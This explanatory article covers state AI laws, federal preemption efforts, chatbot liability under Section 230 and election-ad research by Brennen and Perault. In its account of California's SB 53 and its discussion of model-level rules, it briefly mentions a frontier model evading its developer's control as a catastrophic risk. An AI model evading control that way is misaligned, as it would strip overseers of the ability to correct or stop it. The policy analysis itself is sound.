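# J. Scott Brennen and Matt Perault on state AI bills and AI liability

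## The two researchers and the laws they write about

J. Scott Babwah Brennen and Matt Perault are American technology policy researchers. Their main subject is what US states should do about technology companies and, since 2023, about AI. Until 2024 they worked together at the University of North Carolina (UNC), where they argued that rules for generative AI should target harms and rest on evidence. The questions of those years included how to regulate AI in political ads, and whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes. (Section 230 is the 1996 US law under which courts do not treat an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provides.)

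Brennen now directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), which counts the technology laws that states pass each year. Perault heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues against state rules on AI models, partly on the basis of the dormant Commerce Clause, a court doctrine that limits state laws burdening interstate trade. The two no longer make the same case about federal and state power, so the author and date of each work matter.

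### Careers and funders

UNC's Center on Technology Policy opened on April 21, 2022. UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet* introduced Perault as the center's director and Brennen as its head of online expression, and announced their joint guide for state lawmakers on regulating online content. Both came from Duke University. Perault is a Harvard-trained lawyer who had run global policy development at Facebook. Brennen has a doctorate in media and communication and had led research on misinformation at Oxford, according to the center's *About the Center on Technology Policy*.

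In December 2023 they published two pieces. *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI* (Perault and Brennen, 2023) dealt with political ads, and *The State of State Technology Policy* (Brennen and Perault, 2023) reviewed a year of state lawmaking. Both men were still at UNC in January 2024, when they discussed that review with West on a Brookings Institution podcast (West, Perault and Brennen, 2024, *The state of state tech policy*).

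They left within the same year. Brennen was at NYU by October 30, 2024, when Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) described a study by his team there. Two weeks later, ChainCatcher's *a16z appoints former Facebook policy director Matt Perault* (2024) relayed a report by The Information about Perault's new job. The annual review of state laws moved with Brennen, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) published the next edition, *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), on its website that December. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), published a year later, lists five authors, not including Perault. However, Lawfare's *Matt Perault* lists him as a senior fellow at the NYU center that Brennen directs.

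Since November 2024, Perault has written as an advocate for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and stands to gain if lawmakers agree with him. The firm's page *Matt Perault* describes his job as overseeing its AI policy strategy and helping its portfolio companies "navigate the AI policy landscape." In late 2024, Pluribus News' *Lawmakers are warned that AI regulation could stifle innovation* reported that Perault told state legislators he represented "little tech", the firm's name for startups and small developers. The same article called the firm a key force behind the opposition to California's SB 1047, described below.

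The UNC Center on Technology Policy also had corporate funding, from a different part of the industry. When the center launched, UNC-Chapel Hill named seven technology companies among its funders (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Zoom and TikTok), along with a Cisco research fund and the Knight, Charles Koch and Tides foundations. Several of the companies build large AI models, and several are the incumbents that "little tech" competes with. The center said that it took no money tied to promised policy positions and that its work was independent of its donors.

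The funders of Brennen's current work are harder to identify. CSMaP's *Funding* lists mostly foundations, including Knight, Koch, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Siegel Family Endowment, which give general support. The only technology company listed is Intel, which paid for one doctoral student. The list covers CSMaP, which publishes Brennen's reports, but does not mention the Center on Technology Policy, so it is at best indirect evidence of who funds his work.

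### State bills, liability and preemption

A state bill must pass both chambers of the legislature, or Nebraska's single chamber, before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, but usually only with a supermajority. Colorado's 2026 AI bill moved from introduction to signature unusually quickly. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it was introduced on May 1, passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and received the governor's signature on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) shows that a Senate committee amended the bill on May 5 and sent it to the committee that handles spending.

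Most laws take effect some time after they are signed, and a state agency often has to write detailed rules first. In the meantime, legislators can amend or postpone the law, and opponents can sue.

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, and people usually enforce it by suing for damages. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, liability law determines whether that person can collect damages from the chatbot's maker. Many AI statutes instead set duties in advance and let the state's attorney general seek penalties from companies that ignore them, even if no one has been hurt.

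Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so using powers Congress has given it. A president cannot cancel a state law by order alone.

Much of Perault's and Brennen's work relies on a distinction between use-based and model-level rules. A use-based rule governs what people or firms do with AI. For example, Iowa and Washington passed laws in 2026 restricting health insurers' use of AI, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). A model-level rule governs how a company builds, tests, documents or releases a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

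The case for regulating models themselves is that some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, may arise before there is any user to regulate. The objection is that the developer bears the cost even when every use is harmless. Some laws have features of both types. Colorado's is use-based because it applies only when software helps make certain decisions about people, but it also places duties on the companies that develop the software.

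### California and New York on frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models, and laws usually define them by the computing power or money used to train them. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In an objection close to the use-based argument, he said it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was deploying them in risky settings.

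Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but counts later modifications of the model as well as the original training run. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the law's two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with annual revenue over $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

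A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and review it every year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage. The incident must also result from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human intervention, or a model that evades control. Every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally.

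All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. SB 53 does not ban releasing a model. It has been in force since January 1, 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exists in two versions, and commentary from 2025 is usually about the first, which the legislature passed on June 12, 2025. That version applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model to reproduce what an expensive one can do. According to Gluck, the main duties were to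 write a safety protocol before release, send a copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and disclose safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 1047, the bill barred the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill with its sponsors before signing it in December 2025. The final act largely repeats SB 53, in places word for word. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, report that it drops the release ban, lowers the fines and narrows the incident reporting. The strictest duties now fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California. Unlike SB 53, the act adds no new whistleblower protections, and it creates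 an office that will receive the companies' reports and can add transparency requirements by regulation. Hochul gave no public reason for the changes, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think the Californian approach probably looked less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

As of December 2026, the RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither state's law specifies what officials should do with the reports they receive.

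### Colorado's SB 205

Colorado's SB 24-205, usually called SB 205, instead dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It covered both the developers of this software and the "deployers", the organizations that use it. Deployers had to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including running a risk-management program and doing impact assessments. These requirements drew most of the complaints from business, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

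Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with open reluctance in May 2024 and asked legislators to rework it. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed it to June 30, 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, while a lawsuit was pending. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer in any case. SB 26-189, the fast-moving bill described above, then repealed and replaced SB 205's provisions before they took effect.

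The replacement act relies on giving affected people notice and rights. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that it applies when software processes personal data and its output "materially influences" a decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. "Materially" means that the output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. After a refusal or another bad outcome, they must explain in plain language what part the system played, and the person can ask how to correct wrong data. The act also voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for the second company's discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026).

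Brennen describes the change as "significantly scaling back" the earlier law. That is true of the duties, but the new act still applies broadly. It covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small organizations.

The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its rules were still in draft in late October 2026. Weiser's department had said it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement is not binding and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

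### The federal attempts of 2025

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried three times in one year to stop them, twice in Congress and once from the White House. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing their own rules on AI (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Because it covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, it would have blocked enforcement of Colorado's law along with any on frontier models. It included no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025.

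Late in the year, members of Congress looked for another way to pass the moratorium. Brennen and colleagues reported that lawmakers were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, or introducing it as a separate bill. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that this second attempt also failed in Congress.

The third attempt was an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. It created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court if they were not "minimally burdensome". Brennen recounts that it also directed the Department of Commerce to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order listed kinds of state law that federal preemption should leave alone, including laws on child safety and data centers. A leaked draft had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome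 law, but the signed version did not mention it.

The order has less legal force than the moratorium would have had, because every state law stays in effect until a court or Congress acts. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has that authority, and expect that without Congress the administration can do little to block a law like the RAISE Act. The threat to broadband money could still pressure legislators deciding whether to pass a bill.

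## 2023–2024: liability for chatbot output and rules for AI in political ads

### Perault on Section 230 and ChatGPT

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the hearing that the law would not protect text that an AI generates. Perault (2023) argued the same point at greater length that week in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*. The Court later decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

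A company can use Section 230 to get a lawsuit dismissed only if the answer to each of three questions is yes:

1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an "interactive computer service", roughly an online service that many people can use?
2. Is the plaintiff trying to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker?
3. Does the claim rest on content from *another* information content provider?

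An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content.

Suppose someone types a neighbor's name into a search engine, and the top result is a blog post that falsely calls the neighbor a convicted thief. The neighbor sues the search company. The court dismisses the case because the company runs an online service, the suit treats it as a publisher, and a blogger wrote the falsehood. The neighbor can still sue the blogger.

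Now suppose someone asks a chatbot about the same neighbor, and the reply includes a theft conviction that appears nowhere on the web. The first two answers stay the same, but the third changes. The company's model produced the sentence, rather than a blogger, so the company is responsible for it at least "in part" and cannot use Section 230. The neighbor still has to prove defamation to win.

Perault expected Section 230's coverage to depend on the product. He thought a court might still apply it to a language model that only ranks search results or highlights passages in them, but probably not to one that drafts text or summarizes results.

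### The costs of liability and three reforms

Perault agreed that liability would have some benefits, such as pushing engineers to stop their products from giving out bomb instructions. But he worried more that if any prompt could lead to an expensive lawsuit, companies would offer narrower products, restrict them to vetted users or withdraw them from some states. They would also block lawful speech to be safe. Google and Microsoft could pay the legal bills more easily than a startup, so the market would become more concentrated.

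Perault considered three ways for Congress to respond, including deleting "in part" from the definition of an information content provider and writing an exemption into Section 230 for language models that answer a user's query. He thought this exemption too broad, because companies need some reason to avoid generating illegal content.

Of the three options, he preferred a separate law that would give language models narrow immunity for two years. The immunity would not cover cases such as active involvement in federal crimes. Companies could share data with researchers under legal protection, and government-funded audit committees of technologists, academics and community groups would study the models' effects and recommend permanent rules. He did not expect Congress to pass any of the three.

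Deleting "in part" would help companies less than Perault suggested. He wrote that it would immunize them when a model generates illegal content in response to a prompt, presumably because the user has then contributed something and the company is not responsible for the whole. This makes sense if the user supplies the lie, say by asking for a news story about the neighbor's theft conviction. It is much less convincing if the user only asks who the neighbor is and the false conviction comes from the model. The conviction is what makes the answer defamatory, so a court could easily hold the company responsible for all of it. The company might point to the people who wrote its training data, but none of them wrote about a conviction either.

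The deletion also has a drafting problem, because the content has to come from *another* information content provider. If only someone responsible for a whole text counted as a provider, a user who wrote half of it would not count, and a text with two authors would have no provider. On a literal reading, the company would lose the defense the amendment was meant to give it.

The exemption for language models would be better for the company in the case of the invented conviction, because it depends on whether the model was answering a query, not on where the falsehood came from.

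### Three replies

Jess Miers, then legal advocacy counsel at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* that Section 230 already covered chatbots. She relied on a case about the roommate-matching site Roommates.com, in which the court held that a website becomes a developer of content only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The site lost protection for drop-down menus where users selected discriminatory preferences, but kept it for a blank box where they could write what they liked. Miers compared ChatGPT to the blank box. She also cited rulings that protected Google's automatic search snippets and a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

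The snippet and autocomplete cases are a poor match for an invented conviction, because the words or associations in those cases came from other websites and users. Miers conceded in the comments under her article that the argument about remixing other people's content "isn't the strongest", and preferred to say that the user creates the content by writing the prompt. But a user who asks a neutral question contributes nothing unlawful, so her own test seems to count against the company. Her argument works better for a chatbot that accurately summarizes someone else's defamatory article.

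John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, agreed with Perault about the current law but disagreed about changing it. He argued that the company, the user and the people who wrote the training data are at most co-creators of the output, so Section 230 still would not protect the company. He accepted that lawsuits are harder on small firms, but said the same is true of restaurants sued for food poisoning, and nobody proposes exempting small restaurants from liability. Bergmayer saw ordinary liability as one of the few checks on companies that were rushing products to market. He was willing to reconsider if the products' benefits became clear and frivolous lawsuits were holding them back.

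Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to expand AI developers' liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that ordinary damages cannot deter a true catastrophe, because the developer could not pay them and there might be no working court to order payment. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a disaster, so that the developer pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it did.

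Perault also wrote that a company's costs should match the social harm its product does. He thought the existing rules would make developers pay too much for everyday errors and leave out the products' benefits, while Weil thinks they make developers pay too little for rare and very large risks. Both could be right, since a chatbot that gets someone's biography wrong raises different problems from a model that helps make a weapon.

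### Court cases since 2023

Perault predicted that Congress would "stand still" while courts worked out the liability rules. Courts have led, but mostly without deciding the question he wrote about, whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the first cases, describes judges applying ordinary defamation, negligence and product liability law, often without discussing Section 230.

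*Walters v. OpenAI* resembles the neighbor example. The radio host Mark Walters sued in 2023 over false statements that ChatGPT generated about him, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would take the output as fact. It also treated OpenAI's extensive work on reducing errors as evidence that the company had not been negligent. An AI company can therefore win without Section 230, but the case took about two years, and Perault was worried about the expense of this sort of litigation.

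A Delaware judge allowed a similar suit to continue in July 2026. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot produced false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. As Claims Journal (2026) reports, Judge Meghan Adams called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this stage. She has not decided whether Google defamed Starbuck.

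Some rulings address Perault's point about who creates the content more directly. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), a federal court in California considered advertising made with a platform's own AI tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter conclude that Section 230 may no longer protect platforms from liability for such ads, if other courts follow. In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words. According to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, the summaries had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the decision. The ruling has no force in the US, but the judges distinguished between listing pages and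 summarizing them, as Perault had expected American courts to do.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Brittain (2025) reports that the judge was not persuaded at that stage that a language model's output is constitutionally protected speech, and that she rejected Google's request to rule out its liability for aiding Character.AI. According to Quinn Emanuel, she also found it plausible that the companies owed users a duty of care, given the foreseeable risks of humanlike chatbots.

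A claim like this concerns a product's design, so the answer to the second of Perault's three questions, whether the plaintiff is treating the company as a publisher, may be no. In that case, it doesn't matter who created the text.

OpenAI now faces many such cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Four of the private suits add to a dozen earlier ones from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, many of which are now being handled together in a single California proceeding. One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on December 1 that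 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

A widow is also suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known of his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replies that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

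Section 230 has become less useful even to companies it does cover. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the law is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that the law's main value was ending bad cases early. If the ruling stands, AI companies in those states could face much of the legal expense Perault feared, even if a court agreed with Miers.

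### Liability bills

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, is closer to Perault's preferred reform. It would give developers limited immunity when professionals use their tools, if the developers publish technical documentation.

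California's AB 316, also from 2025, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, still looks to courts to impose liability. Masnick wrote in August 2026 that courts had weakened Section 230 while Congress talked about reforming it. Perault was right that courts would lead. His forecast that liability would mean fewer features and fewer startups is harder to check, because it requires knowing what companies would have built otherwise. He asked researchers to measure those effects.

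### The political ads report

Perault proposed temporary immunity to leave time for collecting evidence before Congress wrote permanent rules. He and Brennen took a similar approach to AI in election campaigns. In 2023, policymakers were proposing watermarks on AI-generated content, disclaimers on political ads that use it, and bans on deceptive uses. Brennen and Perault's report *The new political ad machine* (2024), which UNC's center first released in December 2023, compared the fears behind these proposals with existing research.

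Brennen and Perault sorted fears about AI in political ads into four groups. AI could make deceptive ads cheaper and so more common, make them look more authentic, help campaigns tailor them to small audiences, or add to racial and gender bias. There were very few studies of AI in political ads, so they drew on research into online misinformation, political advertising and bias in AI models.

They found little evidence that political ads or single pieces of online misinformation do much to change people's minds, or that AI would alter this. Ads probably have more effect on turnout and fundraising. They took two of the risks more seriously. Ads may matter more in races for lower offices, such as county commissioner, where voters know less about the candidates and fewer journalists are watching. AI models can also reproduce the biases in their training data. Research on older political disclaimers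 suggested that labels and watermarks would do little about any of these problems.

This evidence is indirect, because studies of conventional ads cannot rule out that cheaper and better-targeted ones will work differently. Brennen and Perault recommended treating their findings with "curiosity, rather than certainty". *Don't Panic Yet*, a later review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly argues that commentators overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections, because mass persuasion is difficult and AI-driven targeting has limited effects.

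The report made ten recommendations, and its main principle was that policy should target electoral harms rather than technologies. Perault and Brennen argued in their summary that it matters little whether someone made a deceptive image with AI or with Photoshop. They wanted Congress and the states to outlaw voter suppression and fund stronger enforcement of civil rights law. They wrote that no federal law prohibits voter suppression, but federal law does ban voter intimidation, so the gap is narrower than it sounds. They also wanted governments to "flood the zone" in local races with accurate information and fund digital literacy programs.

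One proposal was specific to AI despite the general principle. It called for the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance, to publish guidance for advertisers on bias, focusing on bias from AI models.

Brennen and Perault also recommended studies of AI's effects and of different liability rules, and policy experiments, an idea Perault has returned to since. They wanted public archives of political ads and fuller reporting of what campaigns' vendors spend on advertising. Pluribus News highlighted a proposal that campaigns submit copies of their ads with their finance reports.

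### Brennen's experiment on AI labels

States went ahead with labels anyway, and about two dozen had some rule on AI in political ads by October 2024. That month, Brennen's team at NYU published an experiment on the labels' effects. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* lists his co-authors as Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid. About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

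Brennen described the design to Marketplace. Each participant watched two ads for made-up candidates in made-up county commission races. Each ad had no label, the label required in Michigan or the one required in Florida. Michigan's label says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows things that did not happen. Florida's mentions generative AI but not manipulation. The team also varied whether the ad seemed to come from a Republican, a Democrat or neither. Participants then rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidate was and how accurate the ad was, and said whether they would like, share or flag the ad.

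The labels made people think less of candidates who used AI, but the effects were small, partly because many viewers did not notice the label. The labels lowered participants' ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not necessarily those from the other party. Brennen attributes this to participants' already low ratings of opposing candidates, which left little room for a further drop.

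Labels on attack ads hurt the attacker but did not change ratings of the candidate under attack. The researchers had not predicted this. The label's wording also mattered, as people who saw Michigan's label generally assumed that someone had used video editing rather than AI.

Participants also gave the least support to the most common approach in state law, which requires labels only on deceptive uses of AI, and preferred labels on every use. But if voters also trust a candidate less for a harmless use of AI, a universal label penalizes campaigns that follow the rules and gives other campaigns a reason not to disclose. The experiment measured opinions of fictional candidates right after an ad, so it cannot show whether labels change votes.

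Other experiments suggest that a label can damage trust without weakening the message. Campaigns and Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members make campaign ads. The test used two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral race, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without, each shown with and without a disclaimer. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. If lawmakers want labels to protect voters from being misled, that result is a bigger problem than the small loss of trust in Brennen's study.

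In July 2026, Brennen still doubted the value of AI-specific ad laws. He told Michigan Public (2026) that voters typically don't notice disclaimers, and he recommended technology-neutral rules. By then, one ad had shown an AI-generated version of Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, reciting the disclaimer that state law requires. Bridge Michigan reported that AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint.

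### Missing data on AI in elections

In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) argued that nobody had enough data to know how much AI had mattered in the 2024 election, though many commentators had concluded that it hardly had. Their NYU team had tried to build an archive of AI in political communications with the consultants' association, but found just 71 examples. Consultants sent in very few, perhaps because voters dislike the technology.

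Research assistants had to do most of the work by hand. Google and Meta already require some political advertisers to disclose AI use, and they label the ads. But the data that researchers could download didn't include the labels, so the assistants scrolled through the companies' ad libraries looking for a small gray line that read "digitally created". Three other projects had also found fewer than 100 examples each. A Purdue University team, whose collection included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017.

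The authors asked the platforms to add a yes-or-no field for AI use to their ad data. They also suggested that states create public ad archives or require platforms to disclose AI use in machine-readable form. Their archive included cases from county and state races, but far too few to test the 2023 report's suggestion that down-ballot elections are more vulnerable.

A yes-or-no field for AI use in the platforms' data would be only as accurate as campaigns' disclosures. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), a study from November, found that campaigns were using AI more and failing to disclose it. Ads with undisclosed AI would appear in the data as containing none, so researchers would also need to examine the ads themselves.

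## 2024–2026: Brennen's counts of state AI laws and his defence of state lawmaking

### What the yearly reports count

Perault and Brennen started the series at UNC in December 2022 with *The State of State Platform Regulation*. A month later, in *U.S. States Will Dominate Tech Policy This Year and Next* (2023), they explained why they were watching state capitals rather than Congress. In 39 states, one party held the governor's office and both legislative chambers (a trifecta), and most states have no filibuster. In 2024, trifecta states passed 89% of the technology laws. The effect is smaller than it sounds, because 40 of the 50 states had trifectas that year.

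Another reason, Brennen said in an interview with Brookings (2025), was that states had learned from privacy law that they could step in when Congress did nothing.

The reports now count laws in eight categories, which in 2024 were AI, privacy, child online safety, antitrust, content moderation, taxation, data centers and cryptocurrency. The AI category includes laws that regulate companies, but also laws that set up a task force or pay for an AI program at a state university.

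| Year | Technology laws | States | AI laws | States with AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | – | 20 | 15 |
| 2024 | 238 | 46 | 107 | 41 |
| 2025 | 345 | 48 | 159 | 46 |
| 2026, to July 1 | – | – | 109 | 29 |

The 2023 figures come from West and colleagues, and the exact AI figures for 2024 come from Pluribus News' *Lawmakers passed 200+ tech laws in '24, report finds* (2024). Brennen's center usually publishes its report in December, but the 2026 edition was not out early that month, so his July count is the latest.

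The 2024 total is nearly four times the 2023 total, partly because the researchers added categories. In the six categories that both reports include, the number of laws rose by 163%, according to the 2024 report. It rose by another 45% in 2025, when four more states were in session. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

In their 2023 report, Brennen and Perault described three roles states take. Trailblazers write new kinds of rules, barometers wait for guidance from the courts, and passengers follow the federal government. In 2024, Brennen and Zeve Sanderson, the executive director of CSMaP, added bulwarks, which pass laws to protect state policy against federal action. They expected Democratic states to be trailblazers and bulwarks under Trump, and Republican states to be mostly passengers.

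The roles are useful as descriptions but hard to test, because the same law can fit more than one. A Republican state that passes a child safety law for chatbots could be a trailblazer, or a passenger following an executive order that told federal officials to leave such laws alone.

### Did federal pressure reduce the number of states acting?

By July 1, 2026, 29 states had passed 109 AI laws, compared with 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell by about 10% and the number of states by 26%, so the average for each state that passed any rose from 3.1 to 3.8. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have kept some states from acting but had little effect on the total number of laws. In June, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.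 States were still adding laws, but slightly more slowly than the year before.

The legislative calendar explains part of the drop. Four states had no regular session, and Brennen and colleagues had warned that shorter sessions and the midterm elections might slow others down. But the same four states were out of session in 2024, another election year, when 41 states passed AI laws. Of the 21 states with no AI law by July 2026, only ten were still in session. Even if all ten pass one, the year's total will be 39, unless a governor calls a special session elsewhere. So something besides the calendar probably contributed, perhaps federal pressure or the fact that many states had already passed the AI laws they most wanted.

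Brennen looked at which states had held back for evidence that legislators were deferring to Trump. If they were, one would expect Republican states to hold back more. By July, 61% of Republican trifectas and 69% of Democratic ones had passed an AI law, which matches 14 of 23 Republican states and 11 of 16 Democratic ones. Three of the Republican states (Montana, North Dakota and Texas) had no regular session, and without them the Republican share is 70%, about the same as the Democratic share. The figures also imply that only 4 of the 11 states with divided government had acted, but divided government makes any law harder to pass, regardless of federal policy.

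Brennen also compared how much federal broadband money the states stood to lose under the executive order. States with new AI laws had an average of $742.2 million at stake, and states without them had $920.9 million. This difference would fit with the threat having deterred some states from passing laws, but a few big states have a large effect on the averages.

California, with a broadband allocation of about $1.9 billion, was in the group without AI laws in July only because its legislative session had not ended. It has since joined the group with AI laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe Governor Newsom acting on many technology bills, and Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, confirms that California enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas. If California alone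 changes groups, the gap between the averages shrinks by about half, with $779.6 million for states with AI laws and $873.7 million for states without. Brennen's article swaps these averages, which makes the gap appear to reverse. Texas, which has the largest broadband allocation of any state, also raises the average for states without AI laws, and its legislature was not in session.

Brennen could not yet see a simple pattern by party or broadband funding. That seems right, so there is little direct evidence that the executive order stopped particular states from acting.

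### Chatbots, discrimination and frontier models

Federal pressure may also have influenced which subjects states chose. Brennen notes that states were busy in 2026 with child safety and data centers, two subjects that the executive order left to them, but he adds that both would probably have attracted attention anyway.

The evidence that Trump's order affected chatbot laws is weak. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, from more than 100 bills, after only California and New York had passed any in 2025. But Brennen's team had predicted before Trump signed the order that chatbots would be the busiest area of state AI law. The number of data center laws hardly changed, with 28 by July compared with 27 a year earlier, but their content did. For about 15 years, states had mostly given data centers tax breaks, and now both Republican and Democratic states were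 passing restrictions or new oversight.

Most of the chatbot laws require companies to warn users that they are not talking to a human and to deal with risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Eight of the states that passed them were Republican trifectas and six were Democratic. Republican bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental supervision. More chatbot laws followed after July, including the New York law described in the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

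In December 2025, Brennen's team expected the divide between red and blue states on technology to deepen. On AI, the states instead moved toward legislating on the same subjects, but the share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties was 31%, almost the same as the year before.

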